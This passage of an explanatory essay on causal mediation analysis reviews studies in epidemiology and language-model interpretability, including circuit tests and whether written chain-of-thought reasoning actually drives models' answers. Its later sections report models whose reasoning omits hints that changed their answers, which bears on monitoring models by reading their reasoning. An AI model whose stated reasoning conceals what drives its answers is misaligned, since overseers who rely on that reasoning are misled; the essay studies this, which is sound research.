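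For the indirect effect, the method must estimate how toxic the answers to $q$ would be if the block had the activity that another prompt, $q'$, would cause. It does this by giving an answer more weight when the recorded activity $n$ looks more typical of $q'$ than of $q$:

$$\frac{f(q)}{f(q' \mid x)} \times \frac{f(q' \mid n, x)}{f(q \mid n, x)}$$

Estimating these densities directly gave extreme and unstable weights, so Fotouhi and colleagues used entropy balancing, which finds the most even set of weights that removes the correlations between the prompts and the other variables. They also compressed the prompt vectors and the activations to 25 dimensions each, compared each toxic answer with 200 random prompts, and capped the most extreme 5 percent of values at each end.

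Some blocks had clearly larger indirect effects than others before the adjustment for topic, but these differences shrank after it, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it had seemed, with more blocks responsible for it. They show the change in plots but do not quantify it.

### Can topic be a confounder here?

The arrow from topic to outcome is a problem because a language model receives only the prompt, and the conversation's topic is a property of the prompt's words. Once the exact prompt is fixed, topic cannot affect the output in any other way. Two identical prompts get the same answer, apart from random sampling unrelated to topic. GPT-4 may judge political language more harshly, but it does so only in response to the text.

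The treatment in the analysis, however, is the prompt compressed to a list of 25 numbers, and two prompts with nearly the same list may differ in ways that matter, such as whether they contain a slur. Adjusting for topic might recover some of what was lost, but not much, because three clusters carry very little information about a sentence. It would do so by restoring part of the prompt, without removing any outside influence. A slur would still affect both the activity of the block and the toxicity of the answer, so the compression creates the mediator–outcome confounding that the method is supposed to remove.

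If the 25 numbers do preserve the topic, the overlap assumption fails. The weighting requires every prompt to be possible under every topic, but the clustering algorithm assigned topics from the prompt vectors, so each vector has only one topic. This case is probably closer to the truth, because the compression keeps the directions in which prompts vary most, and clusters tend to separate along those directions.

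The toxicity rates also make a large bias unlikely. They were 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 percent in the three clusters for Bloomz, and 5.9, 4.8 and 5.0 percent for Phi-3-mini. If the clusters were equal in size, topic would explain about 0.1 percent of the variance in Bloomz's toxicity labels and half as much in Phi-3-mini's. By the logic of sensitivity analysis, a common cause this weak can seriously bias a regression only if it is almost perfectly correlated with another variable in the regression, in which case there is too little overlap to adjust for it reliably. The flatter curves may result more from unstable weights than from removing a spurious effect.

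Overlap is even harder to satisfy for the activations. The prompt determines them, so an exact pattern of activity normally occurs with only one prompt, and $f(q' \mid n, x)$ is zero. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the compression as a partial remedy, but it makes patterns from different prompts look alike only by discarding most of the mediator.

The unadjusted curves come from the same weighting method with topic left out. The comparison is therefore between two analyses of recorded activity, and it doesn't show that patching studies have mistaken topic for toxicity. Masking each block in turn and counting the toxic answers could show which curve is closer to the truth. Fotouhi and colleagues left masking the identified units to future work. Their practical worry is still a good one, but patching between prompts on the same topic would address it more directly.

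### Confounders that the treatment changes

Confounding can remain a problem even when the analyst has measured the confounder. In Pearl's drug example, the drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. Suppose the headaches also slow recovery by themselves. The analyst must then adjust for headache because it is a common cause of aspirin and recovery, even though it is also an effect of the drug.

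The natural direct effect now requires an impossible combination, in which patients have the headache that the drug gives them but take the aspirin they would have taken without that headache. The headache is included because it is one of the drug's routes to recovery that bypasses aspirin. No recorded data show how a patient's headache with the drug relates to the same patient's headache without it, and the natural direct effect can depend on this relationship.

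Interventional effects avoid the problem by changing the question. Instead of giving patients the aspirin they would individually have taken, the analyst imagines giving each a dose drawn at random from the doses that similar patients take under a given treatment. With $\tilde M_x$ for such a random draw, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling*, define effects that reduce, for averages, to

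$$\begin{aligned}
\text{IDE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,\tilde M_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,\tilde M_{x_0}}] \\
\text{IIE} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,\tilde M_{x_1}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,\tilde M_{x_0}}]
\end{aligned}$$

Interventional direct and indirect effects suit policy questions, because a health service can change the distribution of aspirin doses but can't give each person the dose they would have taken under different circumstances.

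Drawing the mediator at random can make the direct and indirect effects fail to sum to the total effect. Suppose the drug gives half the patients a headache, those patients take aspirin, and patients recover only if they take aspirin exactly when they have a headache. Without the drug, nobody has a headache or takes aspirin, and everybody recovers. Everybody also recovers with the drug, so the total effect is zero. If aspirin goes to a random half of the treated patients, however, only half of them recover, because aspirin is no longer matched to headaches. The interventional direct effect is $-0.5$ and the indirect effect is 0, so they sum to $-0.5$ instead of zero. The indirect effect is 0 even though, under treatment, aspirin rescues every patient with a headache.

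Estimating interventional effects also requires measuring confounders. In their formulas, Zhang and colleagues adjust only for pre-treatment covariates, which they assume remove all confounding between mediator and outcome. A headache caused by the drug would violate that assumption. An analyst who has recorded the headaches can still estimate the effects by averaging over how common headaches are under each treatment, but an unrecorded side effect would bias the estimates, just as $U$ did.

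In a network, patching can supply each prompt's own mediator value, so researchers don't need interventional effects for the reason epidemiologists do. They often compute something similar anyway when they fill a component with activity from randomly chosen prompts. Rountree and colleagues describe the effects in their concept system as interventional. They prove that the system has no confounding between mediator and outcome, because the output depends only on the concept vectors and the input fixes those vectors. Overlap still isn't guaranteed, because it requires the replacement vectors used in training to resemble vectors the encoder produces.

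## Testing whether mediation is complete

Even without confounding, an analyst can wrongly report full mediation because the study was too small to detect the direct effect. Suppose the indirect effect is 0.12, as in the earlier example, and the estimated direct effect is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. The direct effect is not significant (p is about 0.21), so an analyst following Baron and Kenny's steps would report full mediation. But the estimate is 45 percent of the total effect of 0.22. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the data are compatible both with no direct effect and with one twice as large as the indirect effect.

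With four times as much data and the same estimates, the standard error would be 0.04 and the p-value about 0.012, so the same analyst would report partial mediation. Small samples therefore make full mediation easier to claim. Beribisky, Mara and Cribbie (2020), in *An Equivalence Testing Approach for Evaluating Substantial Mediation*, simulated data in which the direct and indirect effects were both 0.25 in standardised units. With 50 participants, the traditional steps could lead to a claim of full mediation more than half the time. Alter and Counsell (2023), in *Determining Negligible Associations in Regression*, say that conclusions of "no effect" based on non-significant regression results are widespread in psychology.

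### A margin for the direct effect

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the direct effect is negligible. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest direct effect that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the direct effect lies outside the margin. The analyst rejects it if the entire 90 percent confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end, each at the 5 percent level.

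For the numbers above, the interval is

$$0.10 \pm 1.645 \times 0.08 = (-0.03,\ 0.23)$$

The test fails with a margin of 0.15. It would fail with any margin below 0.23, and 0.23 is more than the total effect. The direct effect is therefore neither significantly different from zero nor shown to be small, so the study doesn't establish whether mediation is complete.

Beribisky and colleagues use the test to claim "substantial" mediation, since hardly any mediator carries an entire effect. In their simulations with a margin of 0.15 and a true direct effect of 0.25, the test wrongly supported this claim at most 0.4 percent of the time. But the test needs a lot of data. Even when there was no direct effect, it almost never detected substantial mediation with 100 or fewer participants unless the indirect effect was large.

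If the margin is wide, the test can pass even when the direct effect is a large share of the total. Suppose that seven times as much data gave the same estimates as before. The 90 percent interval would run from 0.0503 to 0.1497, just inside the margin of 0.15, although the direct effect would be highly significant and still make up 45 percent of the total. Beribisky and colleagues add a safeguard that has two versions, one requiring the total effect to exceed 0.15 and the other requiring the indirect effect to exceed it. Here the first is met, because the total effect is 0.22, but the second is not, because the indirect effect is 0.12. An analyst who wants to claim that the mediator carries most of the effect should set the margin as a share of the total. At 20 percent of 0.22, the margin would be 0.044, and a direct effect of 0.10 would be outside it however much data were collected.

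Their illustration has a similar problem. In data simulated to match a study of fatigue, depression and disability, the direct effect of fatigue on disability was 0.129, with a 90 percent interval from 0.090 to 0.179. The interval is inside their chosen margin of 0.20, so they conclude that depression substantially mediates the effect, even though a third of the total effect does not pass through depression.

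### Whether a circuit is complete

Saying that a circuit performs a task similarly implies that the network's routes outside the circuit contribute nothing that matters. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed a set of statistical tests for this claim in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. To run a circuit alone, they kept the connections inside it and replaced the activity arriving along all the others, usually with activity from a corrupted prompt. To knock the circuit out, they replaced the activity along the circuit's connections and kept the rest.

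Each of their three strict tests has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

1. **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random input. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit must win between 40 and 60 percent of the time.
2. **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the score of the remaining network is statistically independent of the full model's score.
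3. **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing an irrelevant connection would, in over 90 percent of comparisons. To get irrelevant connections, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in small transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes proportions. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models. Two of these, the induction and docstring circuits, are in toy transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token is "ley". The docstring circuit fills in the next variable name in the description of a piece of Python code. The other two, for name completion and "greater than", are in GPT-2 small. The "greater than" circuit completes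 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (always ties) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Name completion | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
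| Greater than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main results, but the appendix counts it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of its connections stand out from irrelevant ones.)

A pass is weak evidence because, in all three tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. Concluding from a pass that the null hypothesis is true repeats the mistake of inferring full mediation from a non-significant direct effect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the first two tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit's pass on the independence test looks especially doubtful. Its data set has only 40 text sequences, and its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimal places as for two of the circuits that failed. These values are not strictly comparable across tasks,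 but the lack of data could easily explain the pass.

Failures also need careful interpretation. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model, not by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail. In the independence test, both scores depend on the prompt, so an unusual name could lower both even if the remaining network contained no information about the task.

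Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis that it is no different from a random one. All four discovered circuits did well. Those for name completion and "greater than" matched the full model's scores better than random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. Knocking out any of the four also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. So the circuits are far from arbitrary, but they are neither complete nor minimal. The "greater than" circuit could lose about half its connections, and the name-completion circuit about a fifth, with little effect on how well they matched the model.

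In later work of the same kind, Gao and Gao (2026) tested named heads in Qwen3-4B and got a similar result. The set of 79 heads performed worse than the intact model, and the set of 189 performed so much better that it would probably fail the equivalence test by outperforming the intact model too often.

### One test for a direct path and a confounder

Shi and colleagues could switch parts of a network off. In most studies of people, the analyst can randomise the treatment but only observe the mediator. Huber and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this situation that covers two claims at once: that mediation is full, and that no hidden variable affects both mediator and outcome. With $D$ for the treatment, $M$ for the mediator, $Y$ for the outcome and $C$ for the recorded covariates, the observable condition is

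$$Y \perp D \mid M, C$$

In the Saudi experiment, this means that among men with the same covariates who made the same decision about the job-search service, knowing who received the information does not help predict whose wife later applied for jobs.

A direct path from the information to job applications would break this condition, and so would a hidden common cause of signing up and applying. The reason is the same as in the last section, where treatment predicted worse recovery among patients with equal aspirin intake. If men are more likely to sign up wives who are keen to work, then the men who signed up only because of the information have, on average, less keen wives than those who would have signed up anyway. Among the men who signed up, the information therefore predicts fewer applications even if it has no direct effect.

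Huber and colleagues prove that if the treatment is random and affects the mediator, the condition holds exactly when both claims are true. The proof also assumes faithfulness, which means that effects never cancel perfectly. As a check, they listed all 320 causal graphs that fit their assumptions. Of these, 160 have no direct path, 128 have no confounding between mediator and outcome, and 64 have neither. The condition holds in exactly those 64.

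If the data violate the condition, the analyst knows that at least one claim is false but not which. The example of the careful patients used the equations $M = D + U$ and $Y = M + U$, with a hidden common cause $U$ and no direct path. Suppose instead that $U$ affects only aspirin intake and that $Y = 2M - D$. This version has a direct path and no hidden common cause, but every patient has the same treatment, aspirin intake and recovery as before, so no test that uses only these records could distinguish the two cases.

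A direct effect or a confounder may still be present when the test does not reject. The test can miss them when data are limited. In simulations with 1,000 cases, it detected a direct effect equal to 20 percent of the total effect only 21 percent of the time, and a confounder that explained 20 percent of the remaining variation only 28 percent of the time. With 4,000 cases, the rates rose to 84 and 74 percent. The test can also miss them when the confounder exactly cancels the direct effect, as in the last section's example, because the condition being tested still holds. The faithfulness assumption excludes this case.

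The statistic that Huber and colleagues use in practice has a blind spot as well. Let $g$ be the gap in average outcome between treated and untreated cases with the same mediator and covariates. The statistic estimates

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[g^2] + \mathbb{E}[g]$$

and the test rejects when this differs significantly from zero. For the careful patients, $g$ is $-1$ everywhere, so $\theta = 1 - 1 = 0$ and the test would miss a violation that a simple regression would show. Measuring recovery in different units would reveal it, so analysts should look at $g$ itself.

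Researchers can also use the test when the treatment is not random, but then it cannot detect a hidden common cause of treatment and mediator. In simulations with such a confounder and no other problem, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

### Full mediation with a confounded mediator

Kwon and Roth test only whether mediation is full, and their test is valid no matter how badly the mediator is confounded. In the simplest version, the treatment is randomly assigned and the mediator is either yes or no. They also assume monotonicity, which here means the information never makes a man less likely to sign his wife up. This is plausible because they restrict the analysis to men who had underestimated other men's openness.

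There are then three kinds of men: those who would sign up either way, those who would never sign up, and those who would sign up only if informed. Now count the women who apply for jobs although their husbands did not sign up. Under full mediation, the information makes no difference to the wives of men who never sign up. Men who always sign up are not in this count at all, and men who sign up only if informed drop out of it once they have the information. The information can therefore only lower the count, or leave it unchanged:

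$$P(Y=1, M=0 \mid D=1) \le P(Y=1, M=0 \mid D=0)$$

A hidden common cause can't bias this comparison because it compares two whole groups formed at random. The joint test is confounded because it compares men who made the same choice.

In the experiment, the count was higher with the information, so Kwon and Roth reject full mediation. They calculate that the information affected job applications for at least 11 percent of the women whose husbands would never have signed up. A campaign that spread the information without offering the service would therefore probably have had some effect.

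The test can miss a direct effect because men who sign up when informed leave the group being counted. Suppose that 50 of 100 men would never sign up and the other 50 would do so only if informed, and that without the information 10 wives in each half apply. The count of wives who apply although their husbands have not signed up is then 20. The information removes the second half from the count, but if it also directly leads 10 more wives in the first half to apply, the count is again 20. The inequality holds, although the direct effect reached a fifth of the couples in the first half. Kwon and Roth prove that their conditions use everything the data contain, so a sharper test would need further assumptions.

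Both teams analysed the Saudi experiment and a trial in Pakistan that gave cognitive behavioural therapy to women with depression during pregnancy and after birth. Seven years later, the treated women had more control over household finances and were more likely to work outside the home. The proposed mediators were a grandmother's presence in the home and a better relationship with the husband.

| Proposed mediator | p-value for full mediation alone | p-value for the joint test |
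|---|---|---|
| Job-service sign-up (Saudi Arabia) | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Grandmother in the home (Pakistan) | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Relationship with husband (Pakistan) | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Both Pakistani mediators together | 0.654 | 0.013 |

The two tests disagree in the last row. Under Kwon and Roth's test, the data are consistent with the two mediators together accounting for the whole effect, though Kwon and Roth stress that there may be other mediators. The joint test rejects. One explanation is that mediation is full but something hidden, such as a woman's resilience or social skills, affects both her family relationships and her finances. Another is that Kwon and Roth's weaker test missed a direct effect. The results may also differ partly because only Huber and colleagues adjusted for covariates, and they used a somewhat smaller sample of women.

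An analyst who only wants to know whether another mechanism exists should use Kwon and Roth's test if its assumptions are reasonable. The joint test is more useful when the analyst plans to estimate the size of an indirect effect, because a confounder or a missing path would make that estimate unreliable.

### Structures that fit the same data

The careful patients are one example of how different causal structures can fit the same data. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) count the structures that fit data on three correlated variables exactly as well as the usual mediation model. Each pair of variables can be linked in five ways: an effect in one of two directions, a hidden common cause, or a hidden common cause together with an effect in either direction. This gives $5^3 = 125$ combinations, of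 which 16 contain a loop. The other 109 all fit equally well, and six of these have no hidden common causes.

The size of an indirect effect does not show which causal structure is right. In one example, the correlations are 0.10 between treatment and mediator, 0.47 between mediator and outcome, and 0.74 between treatment and outcome. If the mediator affects the outcome, the indirect effect is 0.04. If the outcome affects the supposed mediator instead, the same correlations give an indirect effect of 0.65 from the treatment through the outcome to the supposed mediator. A researcher who tried both models and kept the one with the larger indirect effect would choose the second, even if the first had generated the data.

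Knowledge about the study can rule out structures that statistics can't. Randomising the treatment rules out 104 of the 109, because nothing else can then affect the treatment. Knowing that the mediator comes before the outcome leaves three: the mediator affects the outcome, a hidden common cause links them, or both. If only the hidden common cause links them, there is no indirect effect, however large the estimate.

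Cintron and Thoemmes apply this to two published studies. In one, participants read about a randomly chosen type of protest, rated how disruptive it was, and reported their support for concessions. Three causal structures remain possible, assuming that the ratings causally preceded support, though participants gave both answers in a single questionnaire. The other study proposed that the density of taste structures on the tongue affects sensitivity to disgust, which in turn affects political conservatism. None of these variables was randomized, and even the density of taste structures depends partly on habits such as smoking. All 109 causal structures remain possible, and the original researchers warned against a causal reading.

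The count includes only structures with a link between every pair of variables, so it leaves out full mediation with a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome. With linear effects, that structure can reproduce the same correlations exactly, as in the example of the careful patients. Even with randomisation and a known order of variables, an analyst of linear data therefore has at least four candidate structures to choose from.

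### Setting the mediator

In a network, one patched run can separate all four. Let $D$ be a change of wording, $M$ a neuron and $U$ some other property of the prompt, with $M = D + U$. Here are four possible equations for the output:

| Output | Hidden common cause | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Output with $D = 1$ and $M$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = 2M - D$ | No | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| $Y = M + U$ | Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
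| $Y = D + 2U$ | Yes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $Y = \tfrac12 M + \tfrac12 D + \tfrac32 U$ | Yes | ½ | ½ | 2.5 |

In every row, substituting $M = D + U$ gives $Y = D + 2U$, so recordings of ordinary runs are identical across the four networks, no matter how many prompts the researcher uses. For a prompt with $U = 1$, changing the wording moves the neuron from 1 to 2 and the output from 2 to 3. The last column shows the output when the researcher changes the wording but holds the neuron at its original value of 1. The four networks' outputs now all differ, and subtracting the original output of 2 from each gives that network's direct effect.

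Researchers can rule out the other structures on Cintron and Thoemmes's list without an experiment, because they choose the input and the order of the layers prevents the output from affecting an earlier neuron within the same run.

Experimenters can sometimes assign a mediator to people too, for instance by enrolling randomly chosen women in a job-search service. Kwon and Roth note that this often isn't feasible.

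Patching removes the confounding, but a claim of complete mediation also needs an equivalence test if it is to apply beyond the prompts in the experiment. Suppose a researcher measures the direct effect on 400 independent prompts and finds a mean of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.01, and the 90 percent interval of −0.006 to 0.026 fits inside a margin of ±0.03, so the average direct effect is negligible. But if the effects follow a normal distribution, about 88 percent of individual prompts have a direct effect outside that margin. To claim that the mediator carries nearly the whole effect on most prompts, a researcher should set a margin for single prompts and estimate the share that exceeds it.

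## Written reasoning as a mediator

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the prompt is the treatment, the chain of thought is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome. Anyone can read this mediator, and a researcher can patch it without access to the network's activations. They can replace the reasoning with text written for another prompt, or change a number in it, and then let the model answer.

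The architecture does not guarantee that the written reasoning fully mediates the prompt's effect on the answer. The attention heads that help produce the answer can attend to the prompt as well as the reasoning, so a model could compute its answer directly from the prompt and write reasoning that does not affect that answer. Anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading its reasoning needs to know how often this happens.

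### Four causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted models by which variables affect the answer. Their treatment is the instruction: the task description, any worked examples and the way the prompt puts the question. They distinguish four structures, which correspond to kinds of mediation:

| Structure | Instruction affects answer, reasoning fixed | Reasoning affects answer, instruction fixed | Mediation |
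|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | No | Yes | Full |
| Common cause | Yes | No | Direct effect only |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Isolation | No | No | No effect of either |

The underlying question stays the same throughout, so in the isolation case the model gets its answer from the question itself or guesses. For the same reason, "full mediation" here covers only the instruction's effect, and a model with a causal chain might still take part of its answer directly from the question. Bao and colleagues tested only effects on the answer and assumed that the instruction affects the reasoning.

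To test whether the reasoning matters, the researchers replaced its numbers with random digits in maths problems and negated the last third of its statements in logic problems. For four of the data sets, they also substituted correct reasoning. To test whether the instruction matters, they kept the reasoning fixed and either had GPT-4 reword the instruction (addressing the model as a chef or a detective, for example) or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. They compared accuracy before and after each edit with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right and tests whether one kind of change outnumbers the other by more than chance would explain. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as an effect.

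Three of the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo show how this works:

| Task | Accuracy, no edit | Reasoning corrupted | Wrong answer suggested | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% | Causal chain |
| Addition of long numbers | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% | Common cause |
| Verbal reasoning exam (LogiQA) | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.3% | Full connection |

On the addition task, a wrong suggestion in the instruction lowered the score by 55 points, even though the written steps were the same in both conditions. In a related check on six-digit sums, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote wrong steps followed by the right total 65 percent of the time, and GPT-4 74 percent.

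Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and found four causal chains, five common causes, ten full connections and five cases of isolation. The larger models did not have consistently better structures than the smaller ones. The results cover only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all old now.

### Reasoning models

In September 2025, some of the same researchers extended the work to reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter explanation, then the answer. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. For the reasoning models, they counted an effect of either the thinking or the explanation as an effect of the reasoning.

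| Models | Causal chain | Common cause | Full connection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Reasoning | 63% | 3% | 30% | 3% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had causal chains on five of six tasks. Three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) had them on three, as did an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check.

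Their most direct evidence comes from a small Qwen model that they trained this way. The number of causal chains rose from one to four, but the effect of the model's reasoning, as a share of the largest effect possible, fell slightly on average, from 61.2 to 58.7 percent. The extra chains appeared because effects of the instruction stopped being significant. The drop in the instruction's effect on competition maths, from 13.1 percent to zero, is convincing, but the drop on LogiQA, from 3.1 to 1.9 percent, isn't. On addition the instruction's effect rose from 7.2 to 20.4 percent, and the task's label didn't change.

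In the DeepSeek-R1 results, randomising the long thinking never changed accuracy significantly, while corrupting the short explanation changed it significantly on every task. This does not mean that the thinking has no effect on the answer, because the experiment held the explanation fixed while changing the thinking, which blocks the most obvious route from thinking to answer.

### How much the labels depend on the test

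The two studies share four models and six tasks, and they disagree on seven of the 24 labels. A likely reason is that the later study no longer tested the effects of supplying correct reasoning or rewording the instructions. For example, the label for GPT-4 on GSM8K changed from a causal chain to isolation. Corrupting the model's reasoning lowered accuracy only from 94.6 to 93.2 percent, so without the correct-reasoning test, the later study found no effect.

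Sample size also affects these labels. The 2024 study used 204 logic puzzles from a collection called FOLIO and 600 from another, ProofWriter. Suggesting a wrong answer to GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, which was not significant, and by 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which was. The study labeled FOLIO a "causal chain" and ProofWriter a "full connection". The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least eight changed answers, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.01. Eight answers are 1.3 percent of ProofWriter but 3.9 percent of FOLIO, so a 2.5-point loss on FOLIO could not have been significant. Calling FOLIO a case of full mediation therefore treats a non-significant effect as no effect. ProofWriter's label has better support, because the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 13 points when the model had correct reasoning in front of it.

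The sizes of the effects are a much better guide than the label to whether the reasoning is worth reading. DeepSeek-R1 on addition and GPT-3.5-Turbo on LogiQA are both labeled "full connection", but their effects differ greatly in size. In DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning had 72.1 percent of its largest possible effect and the instruction had 1.8 percent. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 8.3 and 9.8 percent.

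### Direct and indirect effects of a question

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) had already estimated the sizes of such effects in *Making Reasoning Matter*, with the question as the treatment. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each question so that its answer would change. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune. They measured the direct effect as the loss of accuracy when the model was given the new question with the old reasoning, and the indirect effect as the loss when it was given the old question with the new reasoning.

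On GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0, which is close to full mediation. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21.0 and a direct effect of 30.0. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning, it changed its answer only 30 percent of the time, which they treat as a failure to use its reasoning faithfully.

A model may also ignore substituted reasoning because it is capable enough to notice that the reasoning is plainly wrong for the question, such as reasoning about Neptune under a question about Vulcan. The same model might depend heavily on its reasoning when it matches the question, as it nearly always does in ordinary use.

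### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

A hint changes the prompt but not the question, so reasoning written with the hint still fits the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) used three kinds of hint. The first attributes an answer to a Stanford professor, and the second puts the answer in metadata attached to the prompt. The third uses black squares to mark the right option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the real question.

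Earlier researchers had called reasoning unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. By that standard, the three small models Zaman and Srivastava tested were unfaithful in roughly 80 percent of cases or more. A language model classified the cases. In 100 cases also checked by hand, humans found 16 acknowledgements and the model found 14, but only five were found by both. The model's overall rate is about right, but its classification of any one text is unreliable.

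The mediation analysis used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. The direct effect was the change in the probability of the hinted answer from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect was the change from leaving the hint out of the prompt but replacing the original reasoning with reasoning written with the hint present.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, but it was not always larger than the direct effect. It was larger on two sets for Llama-3-8B, while the direct effect was larger on two sets for Gemma-3-4B. The kind of hint made a more consistent difference, with the direct effect usually larger for metadata and the indirect effect usually larger for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata makes the answer obvious, so the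 model only has to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning.

In one of their examples, a hint changes the model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs, and the options include "closed" and "open". Without a hint, it reasons that the path must be complete, and therefore closed. When metadata points to "open", it reasons that the path must be unobstructed, and therefore open. The hint changes one word in the argument, which leads to the wrong answer, and a reader could not detect the hint from the text alone.

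However, the reasoning in this example, like most of the other printed examples, ends by stating its answer. If the analysis kept that final statement, a model could produce an indirect effect just by copying it. This would still be mediation, but it would not show whether the preceding argument affected the output. Cutting the reasoning off before the conclusion would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of copying the answer.

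In the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, by contrast, the metadata hint had negative indirect effects on both sets of questions tested. Pasting the hinted reasoning into the plain prompt made the hinted answer less likely. Yet when given the hint itself, the model switched to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 questions in one of the sets. Zaman and Srivastava think the reasoning may play a suppressive role, giving arguments against an answer that the hint makes more likely by another route.

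Suppression is possible, but there are two reasons for caution. The hinted option was never the model's original answer, so its starting probability was below one half, and probably far below in most cases. The indirect effect can't lower that probability by more than its starting value. The reasoning might also support the hinted answer only when the hint is in the prompt, which would be an interaction rather than suppression. Measuring the indirect effect from the hinted prompt, by putting the original reasoning back there, would distinguish these explanations.

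### Easy and hard tasks

Whether a model needs its reasoning presumably depends on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026). They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

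| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama fit the hypothesis well. Jia and Mu put numerical errors into GSM8K and verbal errors into the other data sets, so differences between the data sets could reflect the type of error. They therefore also put numerical errors into a hard arithmetic task. In Gemma, 64.5 percent of those errors carried through to the answer, compared with 3.9 percent on GSM8K. Within MMLU, where every subject has the same format and kinds of error, the share ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

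Whether an error carries through depends on more than difficulty. The error also has to affect the calculation, since verbal errors in the same arithmetic task carried through only 18.6 percent of the time. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Human annotators found that 24 percent of errors in a random sample had carried through, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels, though the order of the three data sets did not change.

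DeepSeek's distilled model is the exception. It answered only a fifth of BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, yet it rarely followed an error inserted into its reasoning. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking it learned in training.

If that's right, the test can't establish whether this model depends on its reasoning, because a model that catches a planted mistake is reading the text closely. The test has a similar problem on the easy tasks. Gemma reached the right answer on GSM8K without commenting on the error 94.5 percent of the time, which Jia and Mu take as a sign that the reasoning is decorative. But Gemma wrote new reasoning after the error and may have redone the sum there. The result shows only that one wrong step isn't decisive.

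### Edits that no model would write

The edits themselves are a problem in all of these studies except the one on hints. One of Jia and Mu's inserted errors reads "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", and they concede that no model would write this spontaneously. They defend it as a stand-in for wrong material that reaches a model from outside, such as a faulty search result or another program's output. That is a fair use of the method, but it shows much less about what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, which tend to be plausible to the model.

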